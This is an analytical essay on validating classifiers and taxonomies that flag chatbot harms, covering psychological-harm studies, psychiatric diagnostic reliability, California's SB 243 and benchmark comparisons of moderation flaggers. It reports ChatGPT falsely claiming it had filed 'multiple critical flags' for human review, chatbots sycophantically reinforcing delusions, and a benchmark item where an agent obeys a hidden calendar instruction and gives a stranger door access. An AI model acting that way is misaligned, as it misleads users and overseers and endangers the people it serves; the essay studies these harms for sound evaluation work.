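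Brooks reported the harm himself, telling OpenAI that the experience had "a severe psychological impact" on him. This is good evidence that he came to harm, but it is not an independent measurement. Adler also knew the outcome before he ran the classifiers. This matters less because he didn't write the classifiers himself, but he could still choose which results to emphasise. Running the same classifiers on 50 equally long transcripts from users who came to no harm would improve the test with little extra work.

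### Lonely users and dependent users

A much larger study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), compared the results of similar classifiers with what users said about themselves. Researchers at OpenAI and MIT built 25 classifiers for emotional content. Five cover broad themes, including loneliness, problematic use and potential dependence, and the rest cover details such as pet names.

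The researchers first ran the classifiers on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users. Among the roughly 400 users with both flags and survey answers, those who said they considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the main classifiers more often. This is convergent evidence that the classifiers detect some kind of attachment, but regarding a chatbot as a friend isn't necessarily harmful.

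Phang and colleagues also ran a randomised trial, in which 981 of 2,539 recruits completed 28 days of using ChatGPT. They assigned each participant to text or one of two voices, and to personal topics, practical topics or no set topic. Questionnaires measured loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence and problematic use. Participants who were lonelier or less sociable at the start triggered the classifiers more often during the trial. The researchers did not see a similar pattern for initial emotional dependence or problematic use.

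This result casts some doubt on classifier names such as "potentially dependent" and "problematic use". It suggests that a company counting these flags might be counting lonely people. The result isn't conclusive, because a general sample of paid volunteers probably included few people with severe dependence.

The heaviest users triggered the classifiers more often, and by the end of the trial they also reported more dependence and problematic use. But a classifier that flagged messages at random could produce the same pattern, because the trial counted a conversation as positive if any one of its messages was flagged. The researchers acknowledge that this favours false positives in long conversations, and an appendix adjusts for it. Heavy use only weakly predicted how people fared. Its correlation with the change in socialising was −0.22, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation.

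The study also shows why the choice of controls matters. In ordinary traffic, most of the classifiers were 3 to 10 times as likely to flag a voice conversation as a text one. When the researchers randomly assigned people to voice or text, they found no clear evidence that voice led to more emotional conversations. They infer that people who want emotional engagement choose voice. Without random assignment, this existing difference between users would have looked like an effect of voice.

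Phang and colleagues compared groups of chatbot users but had no group that went without a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether a month of ChatGPT made anyone lonelier. All the outcomes were self-reported. The trial also compared initial loneliness with later flags, whereas a test of predictive validity has to compare flags with later outcomes. Its data could support such a test, by comparing flags from the first week with dependence in the fourth.

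### Simulated patients and real doctors

Some researchers simulate vulnerable people to avoid the difficulty of studying them. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health interactions* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues look for what they call vulnerability-amplifying interaction loops, in which a supportive reply reinforces the process behind a user's disorder, as when reassurance keeps someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder asking for more.

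In the SIM-VAIL system, a language model plays a user with one of five conditions, such as psychosis or depression, and one of six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed. Each of the 30 characters talked to each of nine chatbots three times, for 810 conversations of up to ten turns. Another model scored how concerning the chatbot's behaviour was, from 1 to 10. Scores rose as conversations went on and were highest for psychosis and mania. The chatbots behaved significantly better with a control group of simulated healthy users who had the same six aims.

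This study had a comparison group but did not measure outcomes in real people. It shows that chatbots behave worse when a user writes like someone with psychosis, but not that people with psychosis get worse as a result. The study also tested whether a chatbot's earlier replies affect its later ones. When the first seriously concerning reply in each conversation was rewritten to be safer, the chatbot's own replies over the next five turns scored about 0.6 points lower on average.

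The evidence that the chatbot's replies affect how the user behaves is only tentative. In the study's published *Peer Review File*, one reviewer asked for evidence that the user and the chatbot affect each other. The researchers replied that simulated users pushed slightly less hard after a safer reply, but that this was difficult to interpret because the simulated users had been instructed to keep pressing towards their aim. They wrote that a conclusive analysis would need realistic simulated users and validated measures of how users behave.

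The file also shows how the title came to include "clinically validated". The original manuscript used "clinically informed", and its check on the scoring model relied mainly on one psychiatrist, who was also an author. A reviewer objected that the study relied on simulation and automated scoring with too little human validation, and the editors asked for more. The researchers recruited 27 doctors online, who rated 375 exchanges, and then changed the wording to "clinically validated" throughout.

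The model's scores had a correlation of 0.49 with individual doctors' ratings, compared with 0.41 between two doctors. A standard correction for noisy ratings implies that the model would correlate at about 0.77 (0.49/√0.41) with the average of a very large panel of doctors, compared with 0.64 (√0.41) for a typical doctor. The model therefore seems a good substitute for such doctors in ranking replies. However, the researchers first subtracted each doctor's average rating, so these correlations ignore differences in strictness, which matter a great deal for a count that depends on a cut-off.

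The doctors also read the same text as the model, so their agreement supports the fifth premise of the argument from flags to harm, not the sixth. They saw one exchange at a time, although the study's main claim is that risk builds up over many exchanges. Of the 11 who gave a specialty, nine were family or general doctors. Weilnhammer and colleagues say that SIM-VAIL is meant for comparing chatbots, not for predicting the risk to an individual.

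Another reviewer raised a problem of discriminant validity. Good therapy for psychosis relies on validating a patient's emotions and making unusual experiences less frightening, and both can look much like endorsing a delusion. The researchers agreed that validation and reassurance aren't harmful in themselves and that their meaning depends on context and repetition. A flagger for "validation" could therefore flag good care as harm, and telling the two apart would require knowing the effect on the patient.

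### How psychiatrists learned to agree

Psychiatrists have dealt with the gap between agreement and validity for decades. In the 1960s, psychiatrists in New York diagnosed schizophrenia far more often than those in London, largely because they used the word more broadly. In 1980, the third edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the DSM, replaced the short descriptions in earlier editions with checklists of symptoms. Agreement improved, although critics dispute by how much.

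Agreement between clinicians remained uneven in the field trials for the fifth edition of the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders, published in 2013. Two clinicians separately interviewed each patient. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder but only 0.28 for major depression and 0.20 for generalised anxiety disorder, which are among the most common diagnoses. The test was harder than many earlier ones because the clinicians conducted their usual interviews instead of following a script, and patients may have described themselves differently the second time.

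Better checklists would not have shown whether psychiatric diagnoses correspond to distinct illnesses. A diagnosis of major depression requires at least five of nine symptoms, including low mood or loss of interest. This rule allows 227 combinations of symptoms, and two patients with the diagnosis may share only one symptom. Two clinicians could apply the rule perfectly and still group together people with different illnesses. In 2013 Thomas Insel, then director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, wrote that the diagnostic manual was reliable but lacked validity.

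Berlin and Swanda's long definitions of harm categories resemble the DSM's checklists and may well improve agreement in the same way. But psychiatrists can also follow their patients to learn whether people with the same diagnosis respond to the same treatment or are still ill five years later. Someone rereading a chatbot transcript can't learn what happened to the user afterward.

### Following users after a flag

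None of the three studies flagged real users' conversations and then independently checked what happened to those users. To do this, researchers could start by asking many ordinary users for permission to run a flagger on their conversations and link the results to their health records. They would fix the codebook and cut-off in advance and store the flags where interviewers couldn't see them.

Within days of a flag, a clinician would interview the flagged user and an unflagged user of similar age, psychiatric history and hours of use. The clinician wouldn't know which user had been flagged, so the interviews would fairly test whether flags match users' state of mind. Over the next six months, the researchers would check health records for the outcomes Morrin recommends measuring, such as hospital admissions, changes in medication and self-harm. Morrin also suggests measuring more immediate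 effects, including users' level of certainty, whether they will still consider counterevidence and how they sleep that night.

Suppose 600,000 users take part and the flagger marks 0.15% of them for suicidal planning. The outcomes here are invented.

| | Users | Treated for self-harm within six months |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 18 (2%) |
| Not flagged | 599,100 | 599 (0.1%) |

Flagged users are 20 times as likely to need treatment, so the flags have strong predictive validity and would easily justify offering help. The number of flagged users would still be a poor measure of how many users self-harm. Only 18 people are in both the group of 900 flagged users and the group of 617 users who needed treatment, so the flagger missed 97% of those who needed treatment.

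Some of the other 882 flagged users may have been planning suicide without acting on it, so the study needs interviews as well as records. It also needs the records of all 600,000 people, because a group of 900 unflagged controls would contain about one case of self-harm, far too few to estimate how many cases the flagger misses.

Even this study wouldn't show that a chatbot had caused harm. Someone who is becoming manic may talk to a chatbot all night because of the mania. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) note that it is unclear to what extent reported cases of psychosis involving chatbots are new illnesses or existing ones getting worse. Researchers could separate cause from symptom by randomly assigning users to different versions of a chatbot. Morrin proposes supervised experiments of this kind that vary sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user.

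To protect ChatGPT users' privacy, Phang and colleagues ran their classifiers automatically and kept only the labels, so no person could read a conversation to check a surprising flag. Morrin recommends obtaining consent, using secure research environments and keeping names separate from the data. But requiring consent would bias the sample. Users who believe that someone is watching them are unlikely to agree to a study that reads their messages, so the study would miss some of the delusions it was meant to detect. Someone other than the chatbot company should hold the outcome data, because companies are more inclined to publish what reflects well on them, as Adler warns in a post quoted by Santa Clara University.

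The hardest ethical problem is that researchers can't observe a user planning suicide without intervening. They would have to let the company show its helpline as usual and have clinicians ready to act on what users say in interviews. If this help works, the flags will seem less predictive of harm than they are. For example, if 2% of flagged users would have harmed themselves without help, and help prevents half of those cases, researchers will record self-harm in only 1%.

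Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing users just above the cut-off, who saw the helpline, with users just below it, who did not. They could also ask people to donate old conversations, then run the flagger on them without knowing what happened to the donors. This avoids withholding help from anyone, but donors will differ from other users, and families would have to decide whether to donate the conversations of people who died. Observing users without intervening is easier to defend for emotional reliance, because no response to it has been shown to work.

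### What mistakes cost

Consequential validity depends on what a company does with a flag. In the last section's example of a million users, the flagger wrongly flagged about seven users for every one it flagged correctly. That ratio is acceptable if a flag leads to a banner with a helpline number, but not if it leads to a visit from the police.

Ending the conversation can also harm users. Morrin compares it to a therapist walking out of the room when the discussion gets difficult, and cites research on therapy and crisis lines in which abrupt endings were associated with worse outcomes or interrupted care. Morrin acknowledges that no such evidence yet exists for a particular chatbot rule. Flagging can also reduce the privacy of users who are never flagged. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out that companies may have to monitor conversations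 and keep sensitive mental health information to detect suicidal thoughts.

Missed cases can do far more harm. Specific plans for self-harm should be the easiest cases to detect, but an evaluation in early 2026 found that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, showed crisis alerts inconsistently when users described them, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases* (2026).

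Brooks's case shows that detection isn't enough. When he realised that ChatGPT had misled him, he told it to report itself. It replied that it had submitted "multiple critical flags" for human review, which it could not do. Adler writes that Brooks then contacted OpenAI's support team, which advised him on changing the name that ChatGPT called him. Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers that could detect the excessive validation but weren't connected to the rest of its safety process. OpenAI responded that the conversations were with an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

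Acting on flags can also change what they measure. If users learn that the word "suicide" brings up a banner or ends the conversation, some will avoid the word. The number of flags will then fall even if just as many users are suicidal.

California's SB 243, as enacted, requires operators of companion chatbots to "use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" (LegiScan, *CA SB243*). The Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, notes that the law gives no guidance on which methods are suitable. A company might cite its flagger's agreement with trained coders as evidence. A stricter reading would require comparing the flags with what users say when a clinician asks them directly about suicide, which is how health researchers would normally test a screening tool.

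The law gives the public little way to tell which standard a company has met. The annual report must give the number of crisis referrals and describe the company's protocols, and under the statute it "shall include only" the listed information. A company could perhaps describe its flagger's precision and recall as part of its protocols, but it is not required to. An earlier version of the law would have required regular third-party audits, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

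The published referral counts will be hard to compare because the number of flags depends on the cut-off. Two companies with identical users could report very different counts, and the one with the lower count might be missing more people. The law also allows people injured by a violation to sue, so a court may have to decide what "evidence-based" means before any regulator does.

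## Published taxonomies compared against these standards

A company that needs a harm taxonomy can adapt a published one instead of writing its own. People who publish taxonomies usually adapt earlier ones too, so a gap or a poorly defined category can pass from one taxonomy to the next.

### The lists behind other lists

Several newer taxonomies and flaggers draw on the same few older lists. One comes from the industry consortium MLCommons, whose AILuminate benchmark tests chatbots for 12 hazards: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm, hate speech, specialised advice, privacy, intellectual property, defamation and sexual content. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) used these hazards to label harmful prompts in Arabic.

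As worded, these definitions mostly concern what a chatbot's response does, such as encouraging suicide or giving instructions for it. In the hard conversation about the novelist, they would therefore not apply to the user's remark that the character is partly themselves. No category covers the chatbot's claim that it alone understands the user.

Llama Guard, a flagger from Meta, began with six categories of its own. Llama Guard 3 uses the 12 MLCommons hazards and adds one for elections. OpenAI's Moderation service has 13 labels, several of them grouped, such as "harassment" and "harassment/threatening". Neither flagger has a category for delusion or emotional reliance. NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0, another common source of categories, has 21.

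Two datasets from 2023 and 2024 now matter mainly for what developers build with them. BeaverTails has 330,000 question-and-answer pairs in 14 categories of harm. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a flagger trained on 92,000 examples in 13 categories. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes how the gaming platform Roblox used both, along with Aegis, to train its own flagger. The three sources supplied 210,402 of the 384,233 training examples, or 55%. If coders in 2023 misread a category, a flagger released two years later may have learned their mistake.

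### Eight newer taxonomies

Four of the taxonomies in the table below concern psychological and relational harm. Moore and colleagues wrote codes for delusional conversations, and Sharma and colleagues rated Claude conversations for disempowerment. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists harmful behaviours by the companion chatbot Replika, based on screenshots its users posted on Reddit. Ren and colleagues adapted that list for AICompanionBench.

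The other four taxonomies are for content moderation. *Opir* has 996 labels on three levels. In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) built RabakBench for Singapore. It tests flaggers in Singlish (a local English-based creole), Chinese, Malay and Tamil. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) merged nine earlier datasets into GuardZoo. Roblox's taxonomy comes from the platform's own rules.

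| Taxonomy | Source of the categories | Unit and number | Boundary rules | Agreement | Evidence on relevance and missing harms | Public codebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and colleagues | Logs of 19 people who reported harm | Message; 28 codes | Several codes allowed; examples for and against each | Fleiss' kappa 0.61; three coders per message, 560 messages | Psychiatrist on the team | Definitions |
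| Sharma and colleagues | A definition of disempowerment | Conversation; 7 scales with 4 levels | Each scale rated separately | Model matched human rating on about 75% of 350 ratings | Some users later expressed regret | Scales described |
| Zhang and colleagues | Earlier taxonomies, research on relationships, Replika excerpts | Excerpt plus the user's post; 13 behaviours in 6 groups | Some neighbours separated, such as control (open) and manipulation (covert) | Cohen's kappa above 0.67 for every category; two coders, 400 posts | No new themes in the last 1,200 posts | Definitions and examples |
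| Ren and colleagues | Eight of the 13 Replika behaviours | Excerpt; 8 harms and "no harm" | One label only | Cohen's kappa 0.59 between one person and the models' most common answer; 2,123 excerpts | Not reported | Definitions |
| *Opir* | Not explained in the main text | Prompt or response; 996 labels | Several labels allowed; separate branches for benign and uncertain cases | Not reported for people | Three models checked the example prompts; missing harms not reported | List of labels |
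| RabakBench | Local safety concerns and Singapore law | Short text; 6 categories, 4 with two levels | Several labels allowed; written rulings on neighbours | Cohen's kappa 0.68–0.72 between each of three models and the consensus of six people; 50 texts | Not reported | Full instructions |
| GuardZoo | Nine merged datasets | Prompt, conversation or record of an agent's actions; 15 categories | Several labels allowed | No statistic; three models unanimous on 20,133 of 32,460 items | Not reported | Names only |
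| Roblox | The platform's rules | Response, read with its prompt; 25 categories | A label needs two of three experts | No statistic; 2,872 items | Not reported | Platform rules |

The agreement column can't rank the taxonomies because its entries measure different things. Only the figures for Moore and colleagues and for Zhang and colleagues measure agreement between people, and in both cases the researchers did the coding themselves. Three others measure agreement between a model and people. The remaining three taxonomies have no agreement statistic for human coders, although GuardZoo has more than 32,000 labelled examples.

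All 13 Replika behaviours had a kappa above 0.67, which looks like the best result in the table, but the result for self-harm probably depends on one or two posts. Only 23% of the posts the researchers coded by hand contained any harmful behaviour, so the 400 posts in the reliability test probably included about 90 harmful ones. If self-harm was as common there as in the full dataset, about three of the 400 involved it. Two coders who each marked three posts as self-harm and agreed on two of them would have a kappa of 0.66.

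The researchers' evidence about missing behaviours is stronger. After settling the codebook, they coded another 1,200 posts and found no new themes. Any behaviour still missing probably appears in fewer than one in 400 such posts, at the 95% confidence level. The estimate applies only to moments that Replika users chose to photograph and share, which would rarely include gradually growing dependence.

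Zhang and colleagues' taxonomy has no category for dependence. They started with a codebook about outcomes, such as emotional harm and loss of agency, and found notable discrepancies when two of them tried it. They then switched to behaviours, such as a chatbot begging a user to stay, which are easier to code from a transcript. As a result, the taxonomy doesn't cover a user who can't leave. It also counts some trivial behaviour. Misinformation makes up 19% of the harmful instances, and one example is Replika guessing that the French Open is a golf tournament.

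The published total may also be too high. The researchers found harmful behaviour in 454 of 2,000 randomly chosen posts (22.7%), but after GPT-4o labelled the rest, the share for the whole dataset was 29.3%. Chance can't easily explain the gap, since the 95% interval for the hand-coded share is about 21% to 25%. Either GPT-4o flagged too many posts or the coders missed many harmful ones. At the coders' rate, the dataset would contain about 8,000 harmful excerpts instead of 10,371.

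### What changes when a taxonomy is reused

Ren and colleagues kept eight of the 13 Replika behaviours. They dropped disregard for the user's feelings, infidelity, biased opinions, misinformation and privacy violations, which together made up 42% of the harmful instances in the original study. Their taxonomy has no "other" category, so an excerpt showing only one of these harms has to be labelled "no harm" or put in a category that doesn't fit.

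AICompanionBench also changed some of the original definitions. "Sexual misconduct" in the original covers unwanted advances, conversations involving minors, and encouragement of unethical sexual practices. AICompanionBench renamed the category "sexual behavior" and included sexual conversations that the user enjoys. Among the eight behaviours that both studies count, the sexual category rose from 28% of harmful instances to about 61%. The two samples cover different years and were selected differently, so the new definition may account for only part of the increase. But anyone who read the two figures as a trend would conclude that Replika had become far more sexually aggressive, when many of the added cases may have involved willing adults.

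The definition of self-harm changed less visibly. The original covers chatbot behavior that encourages or worsens self-harm, while the new one covers self-harm "enacted either by the user or the AI chatbot". If a user describes cutting themselves and the chatbot responds well, the conversation would fall outside the original definition but could fall inside the new one.

Evidence for the original codebook does not automatically apply to the revised one. The original coders could agree on unwanted sexual advances, but that is little evidence that anyone can agree on "sexual behavior".

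### A thousand labels and a few examples

Each category in a taxonomy needs its own evidence, so a long list of categories can look thorough without being validated. Moore and colleagues tested 28 codes with 1,680 judgments from coders, an average of 60 per code, and the confidence intervals were still wide. Testing all 996 *Opir* labels in the same way would take 59,760 judgments.

*Opir* used a language model to write 30 unsafe prompts for each entry in its taxonomy, and a panel of three other models to check that they were unsafe. This shows that models can produce and recognise examples of a category, but not that people would draw its boundary in the same place. The labels are also spread unevenly, with 177 at the lowest level for biological, medical and environmental harm and 30 for suicide and self-harm. The number of labels therefore doesn't measure how well the taxonomy covers any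 one harm.

The Roblox test set leaves some of its taxonomy's 25 categories almost untested. Of its 2,872 examples, 1,980 break no rule. Suicide and self-injury has 23 examples, seven categories have five or fewer, and three have none. A flagger could misjudge both examples of paid random items without visibly changing its overall score.

Requiring agreement from two of three experts also hides how difficult each category was to apply. A label that all three chose looks the same as one that only two chose. Nandwana and colleagues could calculate an agreement statistic for each category from the votes they already have.

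RabakBench has only six categories and publishes the full instructions that its labelling models received. These include boundary rules that short definitions lack. For example, damage to property counts as misconduct rather than physical violence. Abuse about someone's sexuality counts as an insult rather than hate speech, because the researchers took their list of protected traits from Singapore's constitution and employment guidelines, and sexuality is not on it.

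Publishing the instructions also lets outsiders find problems in them. The instructions give a remark about failing exams and jumping onto the railway track as an example of suicidal ideation. Yet in discussing their results, Chua and colleagues treat a similar phrase as a common Singlish expression of frustration, and criticise flaggers for marking it as self-harm. A flagger that followed the benchmark's instructions would make the same mistake. The instructions also classify swearing about a long queue as misconduct, so it counts as unsafe. Outsiders can't check GuardZoo for problems like these because the paper gives only the names of its categories.

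The table contains no content validity ratios or indices. The usual evidence of relevance is that the categories came from earlier taxonomies, company rules or real conversations, and that one or two experts were involved. This may be enough for content policy, since a company can decide for itself what it prohibits. But it is weak evidence for a category such as manipulation, because applying that label is a claim about what is happening to the user.

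### Matching one taxonomy to another

To compare flaggers that use different taxonomies, researchers decide which categories in one correspond to which in another, a step called mapping. Chua and colleagues mapped the categories of a dozen flaggers to RabakBench's six.

One of RabakBench's examples of an insult tells someone that they are so dumb they probably failed their primary-school exam. OpenAI's closest label is "harassment", so the researchers mapped that label to insults. They mapped "harassment/threatening" to physical violence, because RabakBench puts a threat to hit someone there. A company that added OpenAI's two harassment labels together would therefore get a different count from RabakBench's count of insults, even if both flaggers were perfect.

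Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety has only four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. It has no category for insults, so the researchers mapped its "hate" to "insults or hate". Llama Guard 3 has no category for insults either, so they used "defamation". However, MLCommons defines defamation as a verifiably false statement that is likely to injure a living person's reputation, which hardly covers calling someone dumb.

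The table shows how well several flaggers did on Singlish insults. F1 combines precision and recall into one score by dividing twice their product by their sum.

| Flagger | Category mapped to "insults" | F1 for insults |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | None needed; it received RabakBench's definitions | 68.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | Harassment | 51.7% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | Hate | 44.0% |
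| Google Cloud Model Armor | Harassment | 40.7% |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | Insults | 29.8% |
| ShieldGemma | Harassment | 2.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Defamation | 1.3% |

Llama Guard 3's score on insults mostly reflects the mapping of insults to its defamation category. If it correctly recognises that an insult isn't defamation, the benchmark counts a miss. On suicidal ideation, where the two taxonomies correspond much better, it scored 68.6%, ahead of OpenAI's 64.8%. A company that chose a flagger by insult scores alone could reject one that is better at detecting the harms the company needs to flag.

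Azure's score is harder to interpret because it depends on how Azure's categories are mapped to the test set's. For example, on a test set with 100 insults and 100 examples of hate speech, a perfect flagger with Azure's categories would mark all 200 as "hate". If each of those flags also counts as a prediction of "insult", recall for insults is 100% but precision is 50%, which gives an F1 of 67%, the highest any flagger with those categories could reach. If a flag instead counts as correct whenever the text is either an insult or hate speech, the same flagger scores 100%.

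But mapping doesn't fully explain the scores. AWS has a category called "insults" and still did worse than Azure, which has no such category. ShieldGemma, a flagger from Google, scored 2.5% with a "harassment" category that sounds just like OpenAI's. These flaggers may define the words differently or may be bad at Singlish, and it's impossible to tell which from the scores.

Categories that seem to match can cover different things, as RabakBench's self-harm mapping shows. RabakBench has one level for suicidal thoughts and a more serious one for self-harm that is under way, such as a user who has just swallowed pills. It maps OpenAI's "self-harm/intent" to the first and "self-harm/instructions" to the second, which pairs questions about how to overdose with overdoses that have already happened. OpenAI scored only 14.1% on the more serious level. The mismatch is probably not the only reason,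 because gpt-oss-safeguard had the right definition and still scored only 28.4%.

Chua and colleagues acknowledge that mapping is imprecise. Their main comparison uses a coarser measure, which counts whether a flagger marked a text under any mapped category. The choice of measure can change which flagger scores higher. On the Chinese texts, OpenAI scored higher than Azure on insults (56.4% to 44.7%), but Azure scored higher on the coarser measure (73.6% to 68.2%).

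The coarser measure avoids arguments over which category is right, but the flaggers' policies still differ. A flagger whose makers permit swearing still loses marks for the complaint about the queue. The test also favoured some flaggers over others. Only gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model that takes a written policy as input each time it is used, received the benchmark's own definitions. About a fifth of the Singlish texts came from a search for mistakes by five particular flaggers, including those of OpenAI, Azure and AWS, which makes the test harder for those five. The researchers also reused the Singlish labels for machine translations instead of labelling the translations separately. Language experts rated the Tamil translations 2.5 out of 5 on average, so some may no longer contain the insult that a flagger is supposed to find.

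The published confidence intervals make small differences look more certain than they are. Most extend only 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points either side of the score, but with 1,341 texts in each language, an ordinary 95% interval would extend a few points, and further for a rare category.

### Nine datasets, fifteen categories

Researchers can also merge the taxonomies first and then relabel all the examples, instead of mapping finished results. Mo and colleagues did this for GuardZoo, using examples from nine datasets, including Aegis 2.0, WildGuard's training data, BeaverTails and OpenAI's moderation test set. Some datasets had detailed categories and others had only "safe" and "unsafe" labels. The researchers combined overlapping categories to get 19, then merged those that often occurred together, such as hate speech and discrimination, to get 15.

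Merging harms because they occur together is questionable. Suicidal thoughts and emotional reliance might often appear in the same conversations, but they are different harms and call for different responses. Frequent overlap is a better reason to allow several labels per example, which GuardZoo also does. Of its unsafe examples, 35% have at least two. In one, an AI agent looks up a calendar entry, finds a hidden instruction in it and gives a stranger permanent access to the user's front door. GuardZoo labels this as an agent-safety failure, a cyberattack and non-violent unethical behaviour.

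The researchers didn't trust the old labels to fit the new categories, so they had three language models relabel all 32,460 examples. They accepted the models' labels for the 20,133 examples where all three agreed on both whether the example was unsafe and which categories applied. The other 12,327 (38%) went to professional annotators, who had passed a qualifying exam and worked from definitions and examples.

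This uses people's time efficiently, because it sends them the cases most likely to be hard. But models alone assigned 62% of the labels in a benchmark described as human-annotated, and models tend to make the same mistakes. If the three models were unanimously wrong about 5% of the examples they settled, about 1,000 wrong labels would have gone in without any person seeing them. People could check for this with a small amount of work, by labeling a random 500 of the unanimous examples without seeing the models' answers. If they found no errors, the true error rate among the unanimous examples would be at most about 0.6%, at the 95% confidence level.

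Merging datasets also can't add categories that all of them lack. The benchmark pools nine datasets, and its 15 categories include "mental health crisis" and "controversial topics and politics", but none covers delusion, manipulation or emotional reliance.

GuardZoo shows how much a flagger's score depends on whether it was trained on the taxonomy. Without further training, Llama Guard 3 classified 70% of examples correctly as safe or unsafe, but its average F1 across the 15 categories was 3.9%. Training on GuardZoo's labels raised those scores to 88% and 69%. The low initial F1 evidently came mostly from unfamiliarity with where these researchers had set the category boundaries, rather than from an inability to tell harms apart.

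Some of what the model learned was specific to its training datasets. The researchers held out two of the nine datasets for testing. On those two, the model still classified safety correctly 85% of the time, but its average F1 for categories fell to 29%. Categories that rarely occur in those two datasets may have pulled the average down. Even so, a common set of labels didn't make the datasets interchangeable.

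### One shared standard or a taxonomy for each service

Abdelnasser and colleagues argue for a shared standard because organisations that write their own definitions make it harder to compare models, reproduce results and test whether safety measures work. Their own benchmark illustrates the benefits. It has 8,270 harmful prompts, each in standard Arabic and five regional varieties. Because it uses the MLCommons hazards, the researchers can test whether a model becomes less safe about one kind of harm when the user writes in Moroccan or Egyptian Arabic. Llama Guard 4 already gives its answers in the same categories, so researchers don't have to map them.

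A standard could also let developers and researchers share the work of validation. Independent coders could label hundreds of conversations per category in one large study, and everyone who used the categories could start from its results. A standard would make public reporting more meaningful too, since readers can't compare two companies' counts of emotional reliance if the companies define it differently.

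The argument against a single standard is that services differ in what counts as harm. Nandwana and colleagues point out that talk about dating may be acceptable on a service for adults but not on one for children. Roblox also has prohibitions that a general list would have little reason to include, such as the one on directing users off the platform. Laws and customs vary too, so a worldwide standard would contradict somebody's rules whether or not it treated abuse about sexuality as hate speech.

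Each custom taxonomy used to require training a new flagger. Models such as gpt-oss-safeguard take the policy as part of their instructions, so a company can change a category by editing a document. But a model given a definition may still apply it poorly. Given RabakBench's definitions, gpt-oss-safeguard had the best score in the table for insults, but scored only 14.3% for the milder level of misconduct and 19.1% for explicit calls to harm a protected group.

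Roblox's own test provides limited evidence that its flagger can adapt to new taxonomies. The flagger scored 79.6%, compared with 3.5% for Llama Guard 3 and 15.1% for WildGuard, but its training data included examples that a model had generated from Roblox's policy document. When trained without those examples, it scored 20.3%, so it evidently needed to learn Roblox's rules in training and could not apply them just by reading them. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that Roblox did not train, scored 66.3%, which is better evidence that a flagger can follow unfamiliar rules.

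Different rules do not fully explain the other flaggers' low scores. About a third of the violations in the test involve politics, profanity, sensitive real-world events or directing users elsewhere, which Llama Guard's categories mostly don't cover. But the test also has 124 violations about illegal or regulated goods, 90 about terrorism and extremism, and 85 about discrimination and hate speech. Llama Guard 3 has categories for all of these, yet it must have missed nearly all the violations. Roblox may set a stricter threshold for the same harms, which a comparison of category names would not reveal.

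Each approach makes some kinds of validation harder. A shared standard makes relevance harder to establish, because experts might approve a category for general chatbots that fits a children's game or a therapy app badly. Each service would still have to check the fit itself. Missing harms are also harder to notice, because there are fewer independent lists to compare with the standard. Adding a category later interrupts every series of figures that depends on the old categories, so the standard's maintainers have a reason not to change it.

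Reliability is hard to establish for custom taxonomies because evidence that coders or a flagger can apply one company's definition of harassment doesn't carry over to another's. Berlin and Swanda's experiment with competing definitions of non-violent crime showed how far labels can diverge under the same category name. Every substantial edit to a policy also calls for new tests. One of Moore and colleagues' codes would have needed about 165 messages for a reasonably precise kappa. At that rate, retesting a 25-category taxonomy would mean labelling more than 4,000 messages several times each, and few companies will do that after every edit. Companies also have an incentive to narrow a category whose count has become embarrassing.

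A sensible compromise would be a small shared core of categories for harms that companies report publicly, with each service adding local categories as needed. A flagger could support this with a design like the one Mo and colleagues built to go with GuardZoo, which sends each conversation to one or more small specialist models, such as one for cybersecurity and one for physical harm. To add a new group of harms, developers train another specialist and leave the existing ones unchanged. They also have to retrain the component that routes conversations, so they would need to check that conversations involving the old harms still reach the right specialist.

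Companies that keep their own definitions could at least measure how these relate to the shared ones by having coders label the same random sample under both codebooks. For example, a company could do this for emotional reliance with 1,000 conversations.

| | Reliance under the standard | Not reliance under the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance under the company's definition | 60 | 20 |
| Not reliance under the company's definition | 60 | 860 |

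The company's definition gives 80 cases and the standard gives 120, so the company could multiply its count by 1.5 to estimate the standard count. This is much better than assuming that categories with the same name are equivalent. But the factor holds only while the mix of conversations stays the same. If a new model doubled the 60 cases that only the standard covers, the standard count would rise from 120 to 180, but the company would still find 80 cases and report an estimate of 120.
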